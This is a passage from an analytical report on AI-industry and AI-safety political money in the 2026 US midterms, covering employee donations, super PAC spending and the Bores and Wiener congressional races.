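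The complaint covered just over $10 million. By late October, Think Big had reported paying Lantern $21.3 million, and American Mission had reported paying Summit Ridge $17.4 million, for a total of $38.7 million. That is more than the tracker's total for industry-aligned independent expenditures. The payments covered consulting and other services as well as ads, and some of those costs may not count as independent expenditures.

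The Campaign Legal Center argues that companies so new could not have provided such a wide range of services themselves and must have hired other firms. It says federal law requires the super PACs to name those firms. Leading the Future says its methods are legal. Those other firms may have wanted to avoid publicity, or to keep Democratic clients from learning that they also worked for a network that helps Republicans.

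Vendors' names matter because a super PAC can coordinate illegally with a candidate through a shared consultant. If the public cannot see whom Think Big really hired, it cannot check whether the same firm also worked for a campaign Think Big supported. No evidence has emerged that this happened. The FEC could not investigate because it still lacked a quorum.

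## Capped donations from AI employees and safety donors

While the super PACs bought ads, employees of AI companies gave money directly to candidates, usually a few thousand dollars at a time. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (May 2026) counted 302 donations from Anthropic employees, worth more than $880,000, in FEC filings up to the end of March. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000, and many of the largest OpenAI donors appeared to work on AI safety.

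### Who gave, and to whom

The median Anthropic donor gave $6,500 in total, and the median gift was $3,500, the legal maximum for one election. The average per donor was over $12,500, which implies about 70 donors. A few people who gave to many candidates raised the average. The three largest donors gave about $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000, nearly a third of the total. Giving $146,000 in capped donations requires supporting at least 21 candidates.

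Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, received $186,000 from Anthropic employees by the end of March. Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind SB 53, received more than $110,000. Both totals rose later. Pho and Waldron (2026) reported in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that 45 Anthropic employees had given Bores $254,000 by June, and 16 OpenAI employees had given him $86,000. The table adds the latest figures from the *Anthropic* and Google pages of Transformer's election tracker.

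| Candidate | Anthropic staff, to March 2026 | Anthropic staff, latest | OpenAI staff, to June 2026 | Google staff, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores (New York) | $186,000 | $263,000 | $86,000 | $73,800 |
| Scott Wiener (California) | Over $110,000 | $202,199 | $93,000 | $80,151 |
| Manny Rutinel (Colorado) | Not reported | $191,863 | Not reported | $41,750 |

These totals depend on the employer that donors wrote down for campaigns. One person's $17,500 in donations appeared under OpenAI, though the donor had left for Anthropic in 2024. Donations from a donor's spouse appear under a different employer or none. The tracker's software groups variants of a company's name, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, but it lists some donors twice under different versions of their own names. FEC data also leave out state races. Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts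 candidates and committees while legislators there considered AI safety rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*).

The tracker follows only committees and candidates with a role in AI politics, so its totals are not comparable with the $880,000. Anthropic employees, the best-known capped donors in AI politics, gave those recipients $5.29 million. Only about $1.14 million of that was in capped donations, with $780,000 going to candidates and $360,000 to the company's traditional PAC. The other $4.15 million, more than three times as much, went to super PACs, mostly Public First.

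All seven candidates on Anthropic's list are Democrats, though the tracker also covers Republicans. This is a weakness if the donors want a federal safety law, which would probably need support from both parties. Three of the employees gave $7,000 each to both Mallory McMorrow and Abdul El-Sayed, who sought the same Senate nomination in Michigan. They may have switched candidates during the race. If they didn't, they were acting like donors who want a good relationship with whoever wins.

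### How supporters organized the giving

Bores announced his campaign on October 20, 2025. That day Eric Neyman, an AI safety researcher, published a long argument for giving him $7,000. The blog Astral Codex Ten published a similar appeal to its readers, many of whom belong to the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use their money and careers to do the most good, and many of them think advanced AI is among the greatest dangers facing humanity.

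Both appeals asked people to give on the first day. Campaigns often announce their first-day total, and a large one can attract endorsements from politicians and unions, who don't want to back someone who can't win. It can also discourage rivals from running. Neyman apologized for rushing people and advised anyone who was unsure to wait, even though he thought a later donation would do about 20 percent less good.

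Neyman recommended donating $7,000 to Bores, though Bores could spend only half of it on the primary. The other half still raised the total that the campaign could announce. It was also cheap for the donor, because the campaign would return it if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought was 80 percent likely. By April 2026 no more fundraising reports were due before the primary, so Neyman lowered his recommendation to $3,500. He still recommended $7,000 for Wiener, because California's primary sends the top two candidates to November regardless of party.

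Neyman's appeal linked to a different donation page from the one on Bores's website, so the campaign could tell that these donors cared about AI safety. A candidate needs only 143 people giving $7,000 each to raise $1 million, so a few dozen gifts through the same page would stand out. Bores therefore knew what these donors wanted while he was still a candidate.

Neyman also helped organize a group that ranked candidates by how much a donation would improve humanity's long-term future. People could request its recommendations through a form, but the group did not publish the full list. Neyman wrote that most of the other opportunities were too sensitive to discuss in public. The FEC filings therefore show where the money went, but not how much of it followed the group's advice.

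Supporters also favored capped donations because many of the movement's large funders had money they could not give to candidates. Foundations and other charities cannot legally do so, and a billionaire can give one candidate no more than an engineer can. Well-paid employees could fill that gap with a few thousand dollars each.

Some donors were reacting to the industry's super PACs. Curi (2026) reported in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, started giving after Leading the Future announced its early fundraising. Eliosoff, who gave to both parties, feared that politicians would stop speaking about AI if a rich and ruthless group might attack them. Other donors told Curi that the same fear motivated them more than party or any specific policy. If many people respond this way, the industry's super PACs prompt some of the donations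 that oppose them.

### AnthroPAC

Anthropic registered a traditional PAC, AnthroPAC, on April 3, 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that employees would voluntarily contribute up to $5,000 each per year and that the PAC would give to both parties. A bipartisan board oversees it, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*. Dozens of employees have given in installments of about $416, which would total just under $5,000 over a year.

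The PAC had raised $403,937 by mid-October and had given candidates $198,250 by December 1, according to Transformer's *AnthroPAC*. The amount given is enough for about 20 candidates to receive the usual maximum of $10,000 for a primary and a general election. It is less than Anthropic employees gave Bores on their own. But legislators can see that a gift from AnthroPAC comes from Anthropic, while an employee's personal gift may have nothing to do with the company. A PAC that gives modest sums to both parties suits a company that wants its lobbyists to have access to legislators.

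### The comparison with AIPAC

The blog Astral Codex Ten argued that safety donors could copy the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the best-known pro-Israel lobbying group. AIPAC's supporters are fairly numerous, fairly rich and very committed, so the group can direct many capped donations to the candidates it chooses. According to the blog, effective altruists have the same advantages, since thousands of them have committed to giving away 10 percent of their income. It suggested that a thousand of them could give candidates $7,000 each, or $7 million in total.

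That $7 million looks attainable. About 70 Anthropic employees had given one-eighth of it by the end of March 2026. At their average of $12,500 each, 560 donors would supply the full amount. Later donors might give less, but OpenAI and Google employees were already giving to the same candidates.

It is more doubtful that $7 million would bring anything like AIPAC's influence. According to the blog, AIPAC raised $87 million in 2024 and will spend $10 million to defeat a member of Congress who opposes it. AIPAC's record therefore cannot show how much of its influence comes from capped donations and how much from fear of its outside spending. AIPAC also supports many members of both parties, while the candidates on Anthropic employees' list were all Democrats. The blog's account of AIPAC's influence comes from unnamed political consultants, and the blog includes no test of it.

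Effective altruists had tried electoral politics before. Many of them backed Carrick Flynn, who ran for the House in Oregon in 2022 and was well funded but lost. The collapse of the crypto exchange FTX later that year destroyed the political operation its executives had started and made the movement wary of politics. Compared with AIPAC, the network that formed around Bores was new and had little experience choosing candidates. One donor concluded from Flynn's defeat that it was important to find out early whether voters liked a candidate, and was reassured that Bores had already won elections to the state legislature.

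### Neyman's estimate of what a donation to Bores would do

Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by one percentage point. He wanted people to donate, but he showed enough of his work for others to check the estimate.

He began with the chance that extra votes would matter. A thousand more votes can change the result only if Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than a thousand. In Neyman's simplest model, the winner's margin could be anything from 0 to 30 points with equal probability, so it had a 1 in 30 chance of being less than one point. Bores then had a two-thirds chance of being one of the two leading candidates, and half the time he would be the one who narrowly lost:

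1/30 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/90, or about 1.1%

A more detailed model gave 1.45 percent. Neyman raised the figure to 1.6 percent because he expected about 90,000 votes, which would make a thousand votes slightly more than one percent of the total.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 more votes | 1,000 × $300 | $300,000 |
| Cost of one percentage point | $300,000 ÷ 1.6 | About $190,000 |
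| Adjustment for launch-day money, worth 2.5 times as much | $190,000 ÷ 2.5 | About $75,000 |
| Adjustment for spending that a strong start might provoke | $75,000 × 10/9 | About $85,000 |

The $300 per vote is the weakest number. Neyman usually assumes $100 in a primary with little news coverage, and admitted that he had no good source for that figure. He tripled it for this race, partly because advertising in New York is expensive. The earlier example of a large-market House primary implied a cost of about $480 to $2,000 per vote for a candidate buying television ads. Bores could avoid some of that cost by using mail and digital ads, but $300 is still optimistic.

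The 2.5 in the third step came from conversations with political operatives. It fits the evidence that early fundraising predicts who wins primaries, but nobody has measured it precisely. Neyman gave a 50 percent confidence interval of $40,000 to $170,000, so he thought the true cost was as likely to be outside that range as inside it.

Neyman guessed that Leading the Future would spend about $2 million if Bores's fundraising drew it into the race. The group had spent about $2.5 million on attack ads by April, and Mission Local, counting filings to June, put the group's spending against Bores at $6 million.

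Raising Bores's chances by one percentage point takes about 15 people giving $7,000 each. At $85,000 per point, about 12 would be enough if the whole donation could be spent in the primary, but half of it can't be. Neyman attributed about 60 percent of a launch-day dollar's value to the show of strength and 40 percent to the votes it would win. The second $3,500 adds only to the show of strength, so it is worth about 60 percent as much as the first.

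In April 2026, in his *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, Neyman estimated that another $3,500 would gain Bores about five votes and a little over 0.01 percentage points. His October estimate implied about 0.04 points for the same amount. Three changes account for the drop:

- Donations no longer helped Bores show strength early, so he divided by 2.5.
- The race looked more likely to be close, so he multiplied by about 1.5.
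- Much more money was going into the race than he had expected, so each additional dollar did less, and he divided by about 2.5 again.

The table converts the estimates into numbers of donors. It counts the second $3,500 only as a show of strength, which Neyman thought made up about half of a donation's value later in 2025 and very little of it by April. The last row uses the higher cost per vote from the television example but keeps his other October assumptions.

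| Estimate | Cost of one percentage point | Donors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | $85,000 | About 15 giving $7,000 |
| Later in 2025 | $105,000 | About 20 giving $7,000 |
| April 2026 | Just under $350,000 | Just under 100 giving $3,500 |
| Launch day, at $2,000 per vote | About $570,000 | About 100 giving $7,000 |

Employees of a single company could supply even 100 donors. But one percentage point is a small gain for a candidate who starts with a 20 percent chance of winning, and each point costs more as a campaign gets more money. By April, it took about $700 in donations to gain one vote. Neyman thought volunteers who talked to people they already knew in the district could gain about one vote an hour.

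A donor with only a financial interest in AI policy would have little reason to pay $7,000 for less than a tenth of a percentage point. Neyman's donors had a different reason to give. He estimated that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by about 1 in 5,000, which would benefit everyone alive. That estimate depends almost entirely on his own views about AI, but people who find it even roughly plausible can justify the gift without expecting any personal return. Among those people, this belief solves the recruiting problem that Mancur Olson described.

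### Matching the super PACs

When Transformer published its count, AI super PACs had put about $25 million into congressional races. Each dollar from Anthropic's employees would have needed to be 28 times as effective to have the same effect:

$25,000,000 ÷ $880,000 = 28.4

A commenter on Transformer's article made the same objection, using a rougher ratio of 20. The commenter asked for examples of comparable races where capped money had been that much more efficient, but nobody gave one.

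| Capped donations | Super PAC money | How much more effective each capped dollar must be |
|---|---|---|
| $880,000 from Anthropic employees | $25 million on AI-related races | 28 times |
| $1.18 million from Anthropic and OpenAI employees | $25 million on AI-related races | 21 times |
| $340,000 from both companies' employees to Bores, to June | $6 million from Leading the Future against him | 18 times |

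The evidence on advertising prices and message control does not support ratios anywhere near these. If a candidate's dollar is worth $1.32 of outside money, the $880,000 was worth about $1.2 million. If a candidate's dollar is worth $3, which is plausible only for a new campaign that still needs to hire staff, the $880,000 was worth $2.6 million, about a tenth of what the super PACs had spent.

The comparison is partly unfair to capped donors because the $25 million included spending by safety-aligned super PACs that supported the same candidates as these employees. Donors who want access also don't have to match that total, since a legislator with $25 million in outside support can still take a call from someone who gave $3,500. But if the aim is to decide who wins, capped donations on this scale are most useful early in a race, before either side's super PACs have spent much.

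### Capped donations from the industry's side

Executives at companies with a stake in AI policy also made capped donations, but the known amounts are small. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had introduced an AI safety bill, and OpenAI employees gave Warner another $18,000. OpenAI has no employee-funded PAC and has given nothing to super PACs or candidates, according to its *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*.

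Six people at Google, most of them senior executives, gave a total of $18,500 to Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, according to Transformer's tracker. Five of them gave exactly $3,500, including Kent Walker, one of the company's top lawyers, and Karan Bhatia, its vice president for government affairs. Walker also gave $3,500 to Haley Stevens, a Democrat running for the Senate in Michigan. The access theory predicts gifts like these, from people responsible for a company's relations with government to candidates in both parties. The gifts are weak evidence of the executives' positions on AI safety, since Public First also supported Ricketts.

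Google's other employees gave far more to candidates who favored new rules. Bores, Wiener and Rutinel together received $195,701 of the $274,451 that the tracker attributes to Google staff.

These records cannot show that safety-aligned donors gave more capped money than industry-aligned ones. The tracker sorts donors by AI company, so it misses venture capitalists, and it covers only some candidates. An investment firm partner who gave $7,000 to each of 20 committee members would not appear unless the tracker covered those members. Workers at Google and SpaceX gave millions in capped donations during the 2024 election, Transformer noted, but those companies are much larger and their employees' donations were less focused on AI.

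### Government jobs

Donation records are public, and some safety supporters worry that giving to one party will keep them from getting jobs in an administration run by the other. *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an essay for people who work on AI safety, describes someone who lost an important political appointment because of a $25 donation to Hillary Clinton years earlier. The essay relies on conversations with people who have worked in government, so its stories are hard to verify.

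The risk that a political donation poses to a government career depends on the job. Presidents fill about 4,000 political positions and usually want loyal people in them. The roughly 2.4 million civil servants are supposed to be hired without regard to politics, though the essay reports speculation that the Trump administration has illegally checked some applicants' donations. The essay estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes a civil service job about 20 percent harder to get. Giving to both parties doesn't restore neutrality. Someone who wanted to make up for past gifts might have to give the other party five times as much and explain the change convincingly.

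If everyone who understood AI safety avoided donating for this reason, candidates who took up the issue would face the industry's super PACs without their help. The essay therefore recommends that most technical researchers donate and that people well suited to government work refrain. It expects perhaps one to five senior roles to need such a person. Neyman similarly concluded that donating is a good choice for most technical researchers and a close call for people who study AI policy.

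This division of labor is sensible, but it removes from the donor pool many of the people who could best explain a bill to a legislator's staff. It also gives donors different incentives for each party. Donations to Republicans are much safer for a career under a Republican administration, according to the essay, but the candidates with the strongest records on AI safety were mostly Democrats.

### Whose views the donations carry

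Most Americans still cannot afford to give the $3,500 maximum. Transformer reported that AI companies often pay employees high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and sometimes millions. Many of the donors also live in the San Francisco Bay Area, so they are constituents of only a few House members. Bores ran in Manhattan, so most of the Anthropic money he received probably came from people who could not vote for him.

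The Anthropic employees who gave to candidates, like those who gave to Public First, may have a financial interest in the rules they support. Anthropic told Transformer that its employees donate as private citizens, but its chief executive supported many of the same causes.

OpenAI's employees provide a better test. Sixteen of them gave to Bores even though their company's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the campaign against him. Seventeen gave to Wiener, although OpenAI's leaders had opposed an earlier safety bill of his. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers were not blindly following their employers and could disagree with them because they were hard to replace. People who gave against their employer's apparent interest were probably acting on conviction. But they were few, and employees with less secure jobs may have kept quiet.

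Some donations from people at Anthropic look like an effort to help the company. Before 2026, Tom Brown, one of its founders, had rarely donated and had not supported Republican candidates. That year he gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, and $5,300 to Marsha Blackburn's campaign for governor of Tennessee. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes*, noted that the change coincided with Anthropic's efforts to improve its relations with the Trump administration. Brown's political views may also have changed.

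The industry's largest donors can outspend any group of capped donors. Brockman and his wife gave $50 million to Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump. AnthroPAC would need 10,000 employees giving the maximum to raise that much in a year. Capped donors who become rich enough can also give large sums to super PACs. Four of the Anthropic employees who gave Bores the $7,000 maximum also gave at least $250,000 each to super PACs that supported him or funded his supporters.

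## Two races where both kinds of money met: New York's 12th and California's 11th districts

Alex Bores and Scott Wiener announced campaigns for Congress in the same week of October 2025. Bores had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and Wiener had sponsored California's SB 53, and both sought seats Democrats were certain to hold. Employees of AI companies gave the two men similar amounts in capped donations. In June 2026 Bores narrowly lost his primary after super PACs spent about $27 million for and against him. Wiener won his seat in November.

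### Bores's launch and his donors

Representative Jerry Nadler, a Democrat who had served in the House since 1992, announced his retirement in September 2025. His district covers the middle of Manhattan and is one of the richest and most Democratic in the country. Bores, who represented part of the Upper East Side in the state assembly, entered the race on October 20 and raised $1.2 million that day. No House candidate appears to have raised so much so quickly before, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. The first day's donations were about a third of the $3.65 million his campaign had raised by June 3.

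Supporters such as Eric Neyman had hoped a strong first day would attract endorsements and discourage rivals. Bores later won endorsements from the state AFL-CIO and the city's main teachers' union. But two well-known rivals entered the race after him: Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy with a large social media following, and George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican activist who promised to impeach President Trump.

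By June, Anthropic and OpenAI employees had given Bores $340,000, about 9 percent of what he had raised. With the $73,800 from Google employees, the share was about 11 percent. Transformer also found donors at AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center, so the company totals understate how much of his money came from people who cared about AI safety.

### Attacks and reinforcements

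Leading the Future declared Bores its top target in November 2025. Its Democratic super PAC, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack ad in December and then $326,000 on another about his past work for Palantir, a data company co-founded by Leading the Future donor Joe Lonsdale. Bores says he left Palantir during Trump's first term because of its work on immigration enforcement. His campaign sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling the ad's claims false and defamatory, but Think Big did not back down.

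Three groups spent heavily to defend him. Public First spent through its Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy. Chris Larsen, who co-founded the cryptocurrency company Ripple and has invested in Anthropic, created You Can Push Back. Dream NYC began with a $50,000 donation from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, and later took money from other AI company staff.

The table shows how the outside spending grew. The March figures come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, and the June 17 figures come from Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). The final totals come from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, which summarizes a report by The Verge.

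| Date | Against Bores | For Bores |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | $1.95 million | $602,000 |
| June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus $3.5 million pledged by Larsen |
| After the June 23 primary | $8.15 million | $19.26 million |

Sledge found that the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, together spent $21.3 million on Bores. Subtracting Leading the Future's $8.15 million leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, close to the $13 million NOTUS reported in *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. The other roughly $6 million spent on Bores's behalf must have come mainly from You Can Push Back and Dream NYC.

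Outside groups therefore spent more than twice as much supporting Bores as opposing him. The super PACs supporting him spent $19.26 million, over five times what his own campaign raised. The $340,000 from Anthropic and OpenAI employees equaled less than 2% of what those super PACs spent, though it may have mattered more early in the race.

News reports often described the race as a fight between two companies, whose executives, employees and investors paid for part of the campaign on each side. There is no evidence that either company itself paid for the ads, although Fortune (2026) wrote that the two had spent $27 million. Anthropic's gift to Public First's nonprofit could not be used for federal elections. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Public First, told Brown and colleagues that the organization had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic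 gave anything.

### What the ads and the other candidates said

As money arrived to support Bores, his opponents made it an issue, and Leading the Future argued that he was the candidate who had been bought. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate in June were about him. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In the second, a robotic voice played an AI super PAC built to destroy him with money from Trump's donors. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

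The other candidates made the same accusation. Schlossberg told Bores, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Lasher and Schlossberg also suggested that Larsen's support would make Bores a puppet of the cryptocurrency industry. Bores replied that the race was between people who wanted to regulate powerful companies and people who did not.

Leading the Future's disagreement with Bores was narrower than the ads implied. The group opposed his first version of the RAISE Act but accepted the modified version that became law, and it says it supports regulation as long as Congress takes the lead. Bores had also called for federal standards. The two sides disagreed about how strict those standards should be and whether states could act in the meantime.

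### The polls and the vote

Public polls of these candidates began in February, two months after the first attack ad, so they cannot show where Bores stood before the attacks. Early polls also contradicted one another. Leading the Future and Public First each gave Transformer a poll from the last week of February that seemed to show that its own spending was working.

| Poll | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway | Undecided |
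|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, February 22–25 | 11% | 6% | 23% | 13% | 36% |
| Public First, February 26–27 | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% | 30% |
| Hart Research, March 9–13 | 19% | 14% | 22% | 10% | 31% |
| Hart Research, May 6–9 | 21% | 20% | 17% | 10% | 28% |
| Emerson College, May 16–17 | 20% | 22% | 11% | 10% | 32% |
| Primary result, June 23 | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | 6.1% | |

The two Hart Research polls are the fairest to compare because the same firm conducted both. Bores gained 2 points from the first to the second and Lasher gained 6, but each poll had a margin of error of 5 points. From the Emerson poll to the primary, while the super PACs were spending most of their money, Bores gained 15 points and Lasher 17. Undecided voters seem to have split almost evenly between the two candidates.

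Lasher won by 4,303 votes out of about 108,000. The candidates' own fundraising was a poor guide to the result:

| Candidate | Raised by June 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | $2.62 million | 41,940 |
| Alex Bores | $3.65 million | 37,637 |
| Jack Schlossberg | $3.92 million | 11,719 |
| Nina Schwalbe | $0.57 million | 7,819 |
| George Conway | $6.65 million | 6,588 |

Conway raised the most and finished fifth, behind Schwalbe, a scientist who had raised less than a tenth as much. The super PACs supporting Bores spent more than $500 for every vote he received.

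### Why Bores lost

Bores was an underdog before anyone attacked him. Neyman, who wanted him to win, gave him a 20 percent chance in October 2025. By April 2026 Neyman had raised his estimate to 30 percent, partly because he thought the attacks had brought Bores favorable national coverage (*Update on the Alex Bores campaign*). He believed that Leading the Future had targeted a candidate who would probably lose, so that it could take credit for the defeat and frighten other politicians.

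The attacks could still have caused Bores's loss. In the earlier example of a House primary, $1 million of outside television advertising moved at least 0.6 percent of the vote. At that rate, $8.15 million of attacks would have taken about 5 points from Bores, who lost by 4. But the $19.26 million spent to help him would have added about 12 points. Both estimates are too high, since airtime in New York is expensive and each additional ad has less effect than the one before.

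Spending on support was 2.4 times spending on attacks. If effect grows in proportion to spending, attacks would have to be 2.4 times as effective as an equal amount of support for the two sides to cancel out. If a group instead has to quadruple its spending to double its effect, attacks would need to be only about 1.5 times as effective. Experiments suggest that attacks by unfamiliar groups can work better than other ads, so the two sides' money may have roughly canceled out.

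Without the attacks, Bores would also have had less than the $19 million of support he received. Larsen said he got involved because of "OpenAI's threats to make examples of candidates" who wanted regulation, and Public First exists to oppose Leading the Future. With little outside money on either side, Bores might have finished further behind.

Lasher had strong backing that had nothing to do with AI. He was endorsed by Nadler, for whom he once worked, Governor Kathy Hochul, and two candidates who dropped out, Erik Bottcher and Liam Elkind. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed him and promised to spend $5 million to support him, more than Bores's campaign raised in total.

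Lasher also had the better geographic base. In 2022, redistricting forced Nadler to run against another incumbent, Carolyn Maloney. Nadler's supporters on the Upper West Side helped him beat Maloney, who was stronger on the Upper East Side. Maloney endorsed Bores in 2026. Lasher won the Upper West Side comfortably, as expected, but also won many Upper East Side precincts that observers had expected Bores to carry. Bores did best in younger neighborhoods such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

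Local loyalties explain Lasher's strength on the Upper West Side but not his success near Bores's home, where voters may have trusted Nadler and Hochul, disliked what they heard about Palantir, or objected to the billionaires on Bores's side. The precinct results don't show which of these reasons mattered.

The other candidates probably mattered less. They received about 28,300 votes in total, and if all those voters had chosen between Lasher and Bores, Bores would have needed about 58 percent of them to win. That is possible, but I see no clear reason to think supporters of Schlossberg, Schwalbe and Conway favored him by so much. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, could have influenced more voters, but he stayed out of the race (Strauss, 2026, *'Mensch of Manhattan' Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler's seat*). All three candidates he endorsed in other House primaries that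 day won (NPR, 2026, *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*).

The charge that Bores depended on billionaires is harder to assess. It was partly true of his outside support, but not of his campaign's own funds, which came from capped donations. Brendan Steinhauser, a political strategist who runs an AI safety advocacy group, told Transformer that capped donations may attract less negative attention than super PAC money. In the New York debates, Bores's rivals concentrated on his outside backers, which fits that view. But candidates attack whoever they think is ahead, and some observers took the attacks as a sign that Bores was the frontrunner. No poll shows how many votes he lost because of the charge.

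Lasher's endorsements and local base are together enough to explain a four-point defeat. Leading the Future may have made the difference in so close a race, but the evidence does not show that it did.

### How much the result changed for AI policy

Lasher had supported the RAISE Act in the state assembly. Carson said before the primary that Lasher was "very good on AI issues too" and told Brown and colleagues, "We win either way." Bores could not name any policy on which he and Lasher disagreed when a *New Yorker* reporter interviewed him during the campaign.

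In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them on protecting "our kids, our jobs, our environment." Fortune noted that no AI company had spent heavily to elect him. He owes less to either side's donors than Bores would have, and may be freer to oppose both.

If Bores and Lasher would vote the same way, replacing one with the other changes little on the House floor. They might still differ in how hard they would work on AI. Bores is a former computer engineer who made AI a central issue of his campaign, and Neyman expected House Democrats to treat him as an expert from his first term. His defeat probably matters most for work such as drafting amendments, finding cosponsors and noticing when a change in wording would exempt a company. Lasher could do that work, but he did not campaign on it.

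Leading the Future therefore gained little directly from getting Lasher instead of Bores. Its spending makes more sense as an attempt to influence politicians elsewhere, who may pay more attention to Bores's defeat than to Lasher's record.

### Wiener's race in San Francisco

Wiener entered his race prepared to challenge Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, in heavily Democratic San Francisco. Pelosi then decided to retire, which gave the city its first open House seat in nearly four decades, according to KQED's *Scott Wiener Leads in San Francisco Congressional Race to Succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

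Safety-aligned donors supported Wiener much as they supported Bores. Long appeals appeared on the forum LessWrong when the two men launched their campaigns, and many commenters said they had given each man the $7,000 maximum. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave Wiener a total of about $375,000 and Bores about $423,000.

Wiener could use more of the money because his race continued to November, which let him spend both halves of a $7,000 donation. If each of these donations had been $7,000, Bores could have spent only about $211,000 of his $423,000, while Wiener could have spent all $375,000.

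Public First also supported Wiener. When Bores and Wiener announced their candidacies, Transformer predicted that industry super PACs would target both to punish advocates of AI safety laws. Leading the Future did target Bores, but there is no sign that it campaigned against Wiener on a similar scale. The group may have held back because it thought Wiener was likely to win, and a failed attack could have weakened its threats against other politicians.

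In November, Wiener faced Connie Chan, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. Pelosi endorsed Chan (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Wiener led 57 percent to 43 in the first batch of results, with 29 percent of the votes counted (Gilman and Zhou, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*, 2026). Chan conceded the next day (Zhou and Rivano Barros, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*, 2026).

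### Comparing the two races

Two sponsors of similar laws received similar capped donations, and the one the industry attacked lost. But the two differed in many other ways, so these races are a weak test of whether the attacks decided the outcome.

| | Bores | Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Donations from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google staff | About $423,000 | About $375,000 |
| Industry super PAC campaign against him | $8.15 million | No sign of a comparable campaign |
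| Previous office | State assembly, part of the Upper East Side | State senate, San Francisco |
| Retiring member's choice | Micah Lasher | Connie Chan |
| Deciding election | Primary with eight candidates | General election with two candidates |
| Result | Lost by 4 points | Won |

Wiener's previous office may have been his greatest advantage. A California state senator represents more people than a member of Congress, and Wiener had represented San Francisco since 2016. Most of the voters in his race had been his constituents for years. A New York assembly district has about a sixth as many people as a congressional district, so most voters in Bores's race had never had a chance to vote for him. Wiener had also passed more than 100 state laws on many subjects, which gave him a reputation that did not depend on AI.

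Endorsements do not explain both results in the same way, because Nadler's chosen successor, Lasher, won and Pelosi's lost. Pelosi had also endorsed Schlossberg in the New York race, where he finished a distant third. Nadler's support may have helped Lasher because he was already a strong candidate, or because voters needed a way to choose among several little-known candidates.

Chance could produce the same pair of results even if the money had no effect. Suppose Bores had a 20 percent chance of winning, as Neyman first thought, and Wiener had a 70 percent chance (an invented figure). The probability that Bores would lose and Wiener would win is then:

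0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56

That makes it the most likely outcome before either side spends a dollar. If the margins of similar primaries typically vary by 10 points for unrelated reasons, a researcher would need about 60 races with attacks and 60 without to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect. By the day after the New York primary, Leading the Future had taken part in nearly 30 races of all kinds, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). It also chose its targets, so even a larger sample would mix the effect of its ads with its judgment about who was likely to lose.

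The two races are better evidence of how donors behave than of how money shapes legislators' positions. Individual donors, whose contributions are capped, supported both men early. Super PACs waited, then spent heavily, mostly in the race where an opponent was already spending.

### What each side took from the results

Before the primary, Bores warned that the spending against him would deter other legislators from regulating AI. In an op-ed listed on The Nation's *Alex Bores* (2026), he argued that every other politician would learn from his race what to expect from the industry. By that reasoning, his defeat hurt his cause. Neyman had predicted that politicians would draw very different lessons from a one-point win and a one-point loss, even though the two results would be almost identical evidence of Leading the Future's strength.

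Supporters could still argue that the attacks had backfired by raising the profile of AI. Neyman had expected Bores to say little about AI because few voters cared about it. After Leading the Future targeted him, Bores talked about it constantly and gave interviews to national media that rarely cover first-time House candidates. Axios concluded that industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters. The claim is convincing for Bores's campaign but weaker as an explanation of the public's wider interest in AI, since data centers and fears about jobs were drawing attention nationwide.

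Axios thought Bores's loss was neither a simple victory for super PAC money nor a sign that candidates would abandon AI safety. A tally like Fairshake's would count his defeat as a win for Leading the Future, even though the seat went to another supporter of the RAISE Act.

Sledge suggested that the New York race forced the AI industry to take a less public role. But Public First also cut back sharply after the primaries, and it had no reason to fear being seen as an enemy of regulation. Both networks may have concluded that their money would have more influence in a primary than in a general election that voters would decide by party.

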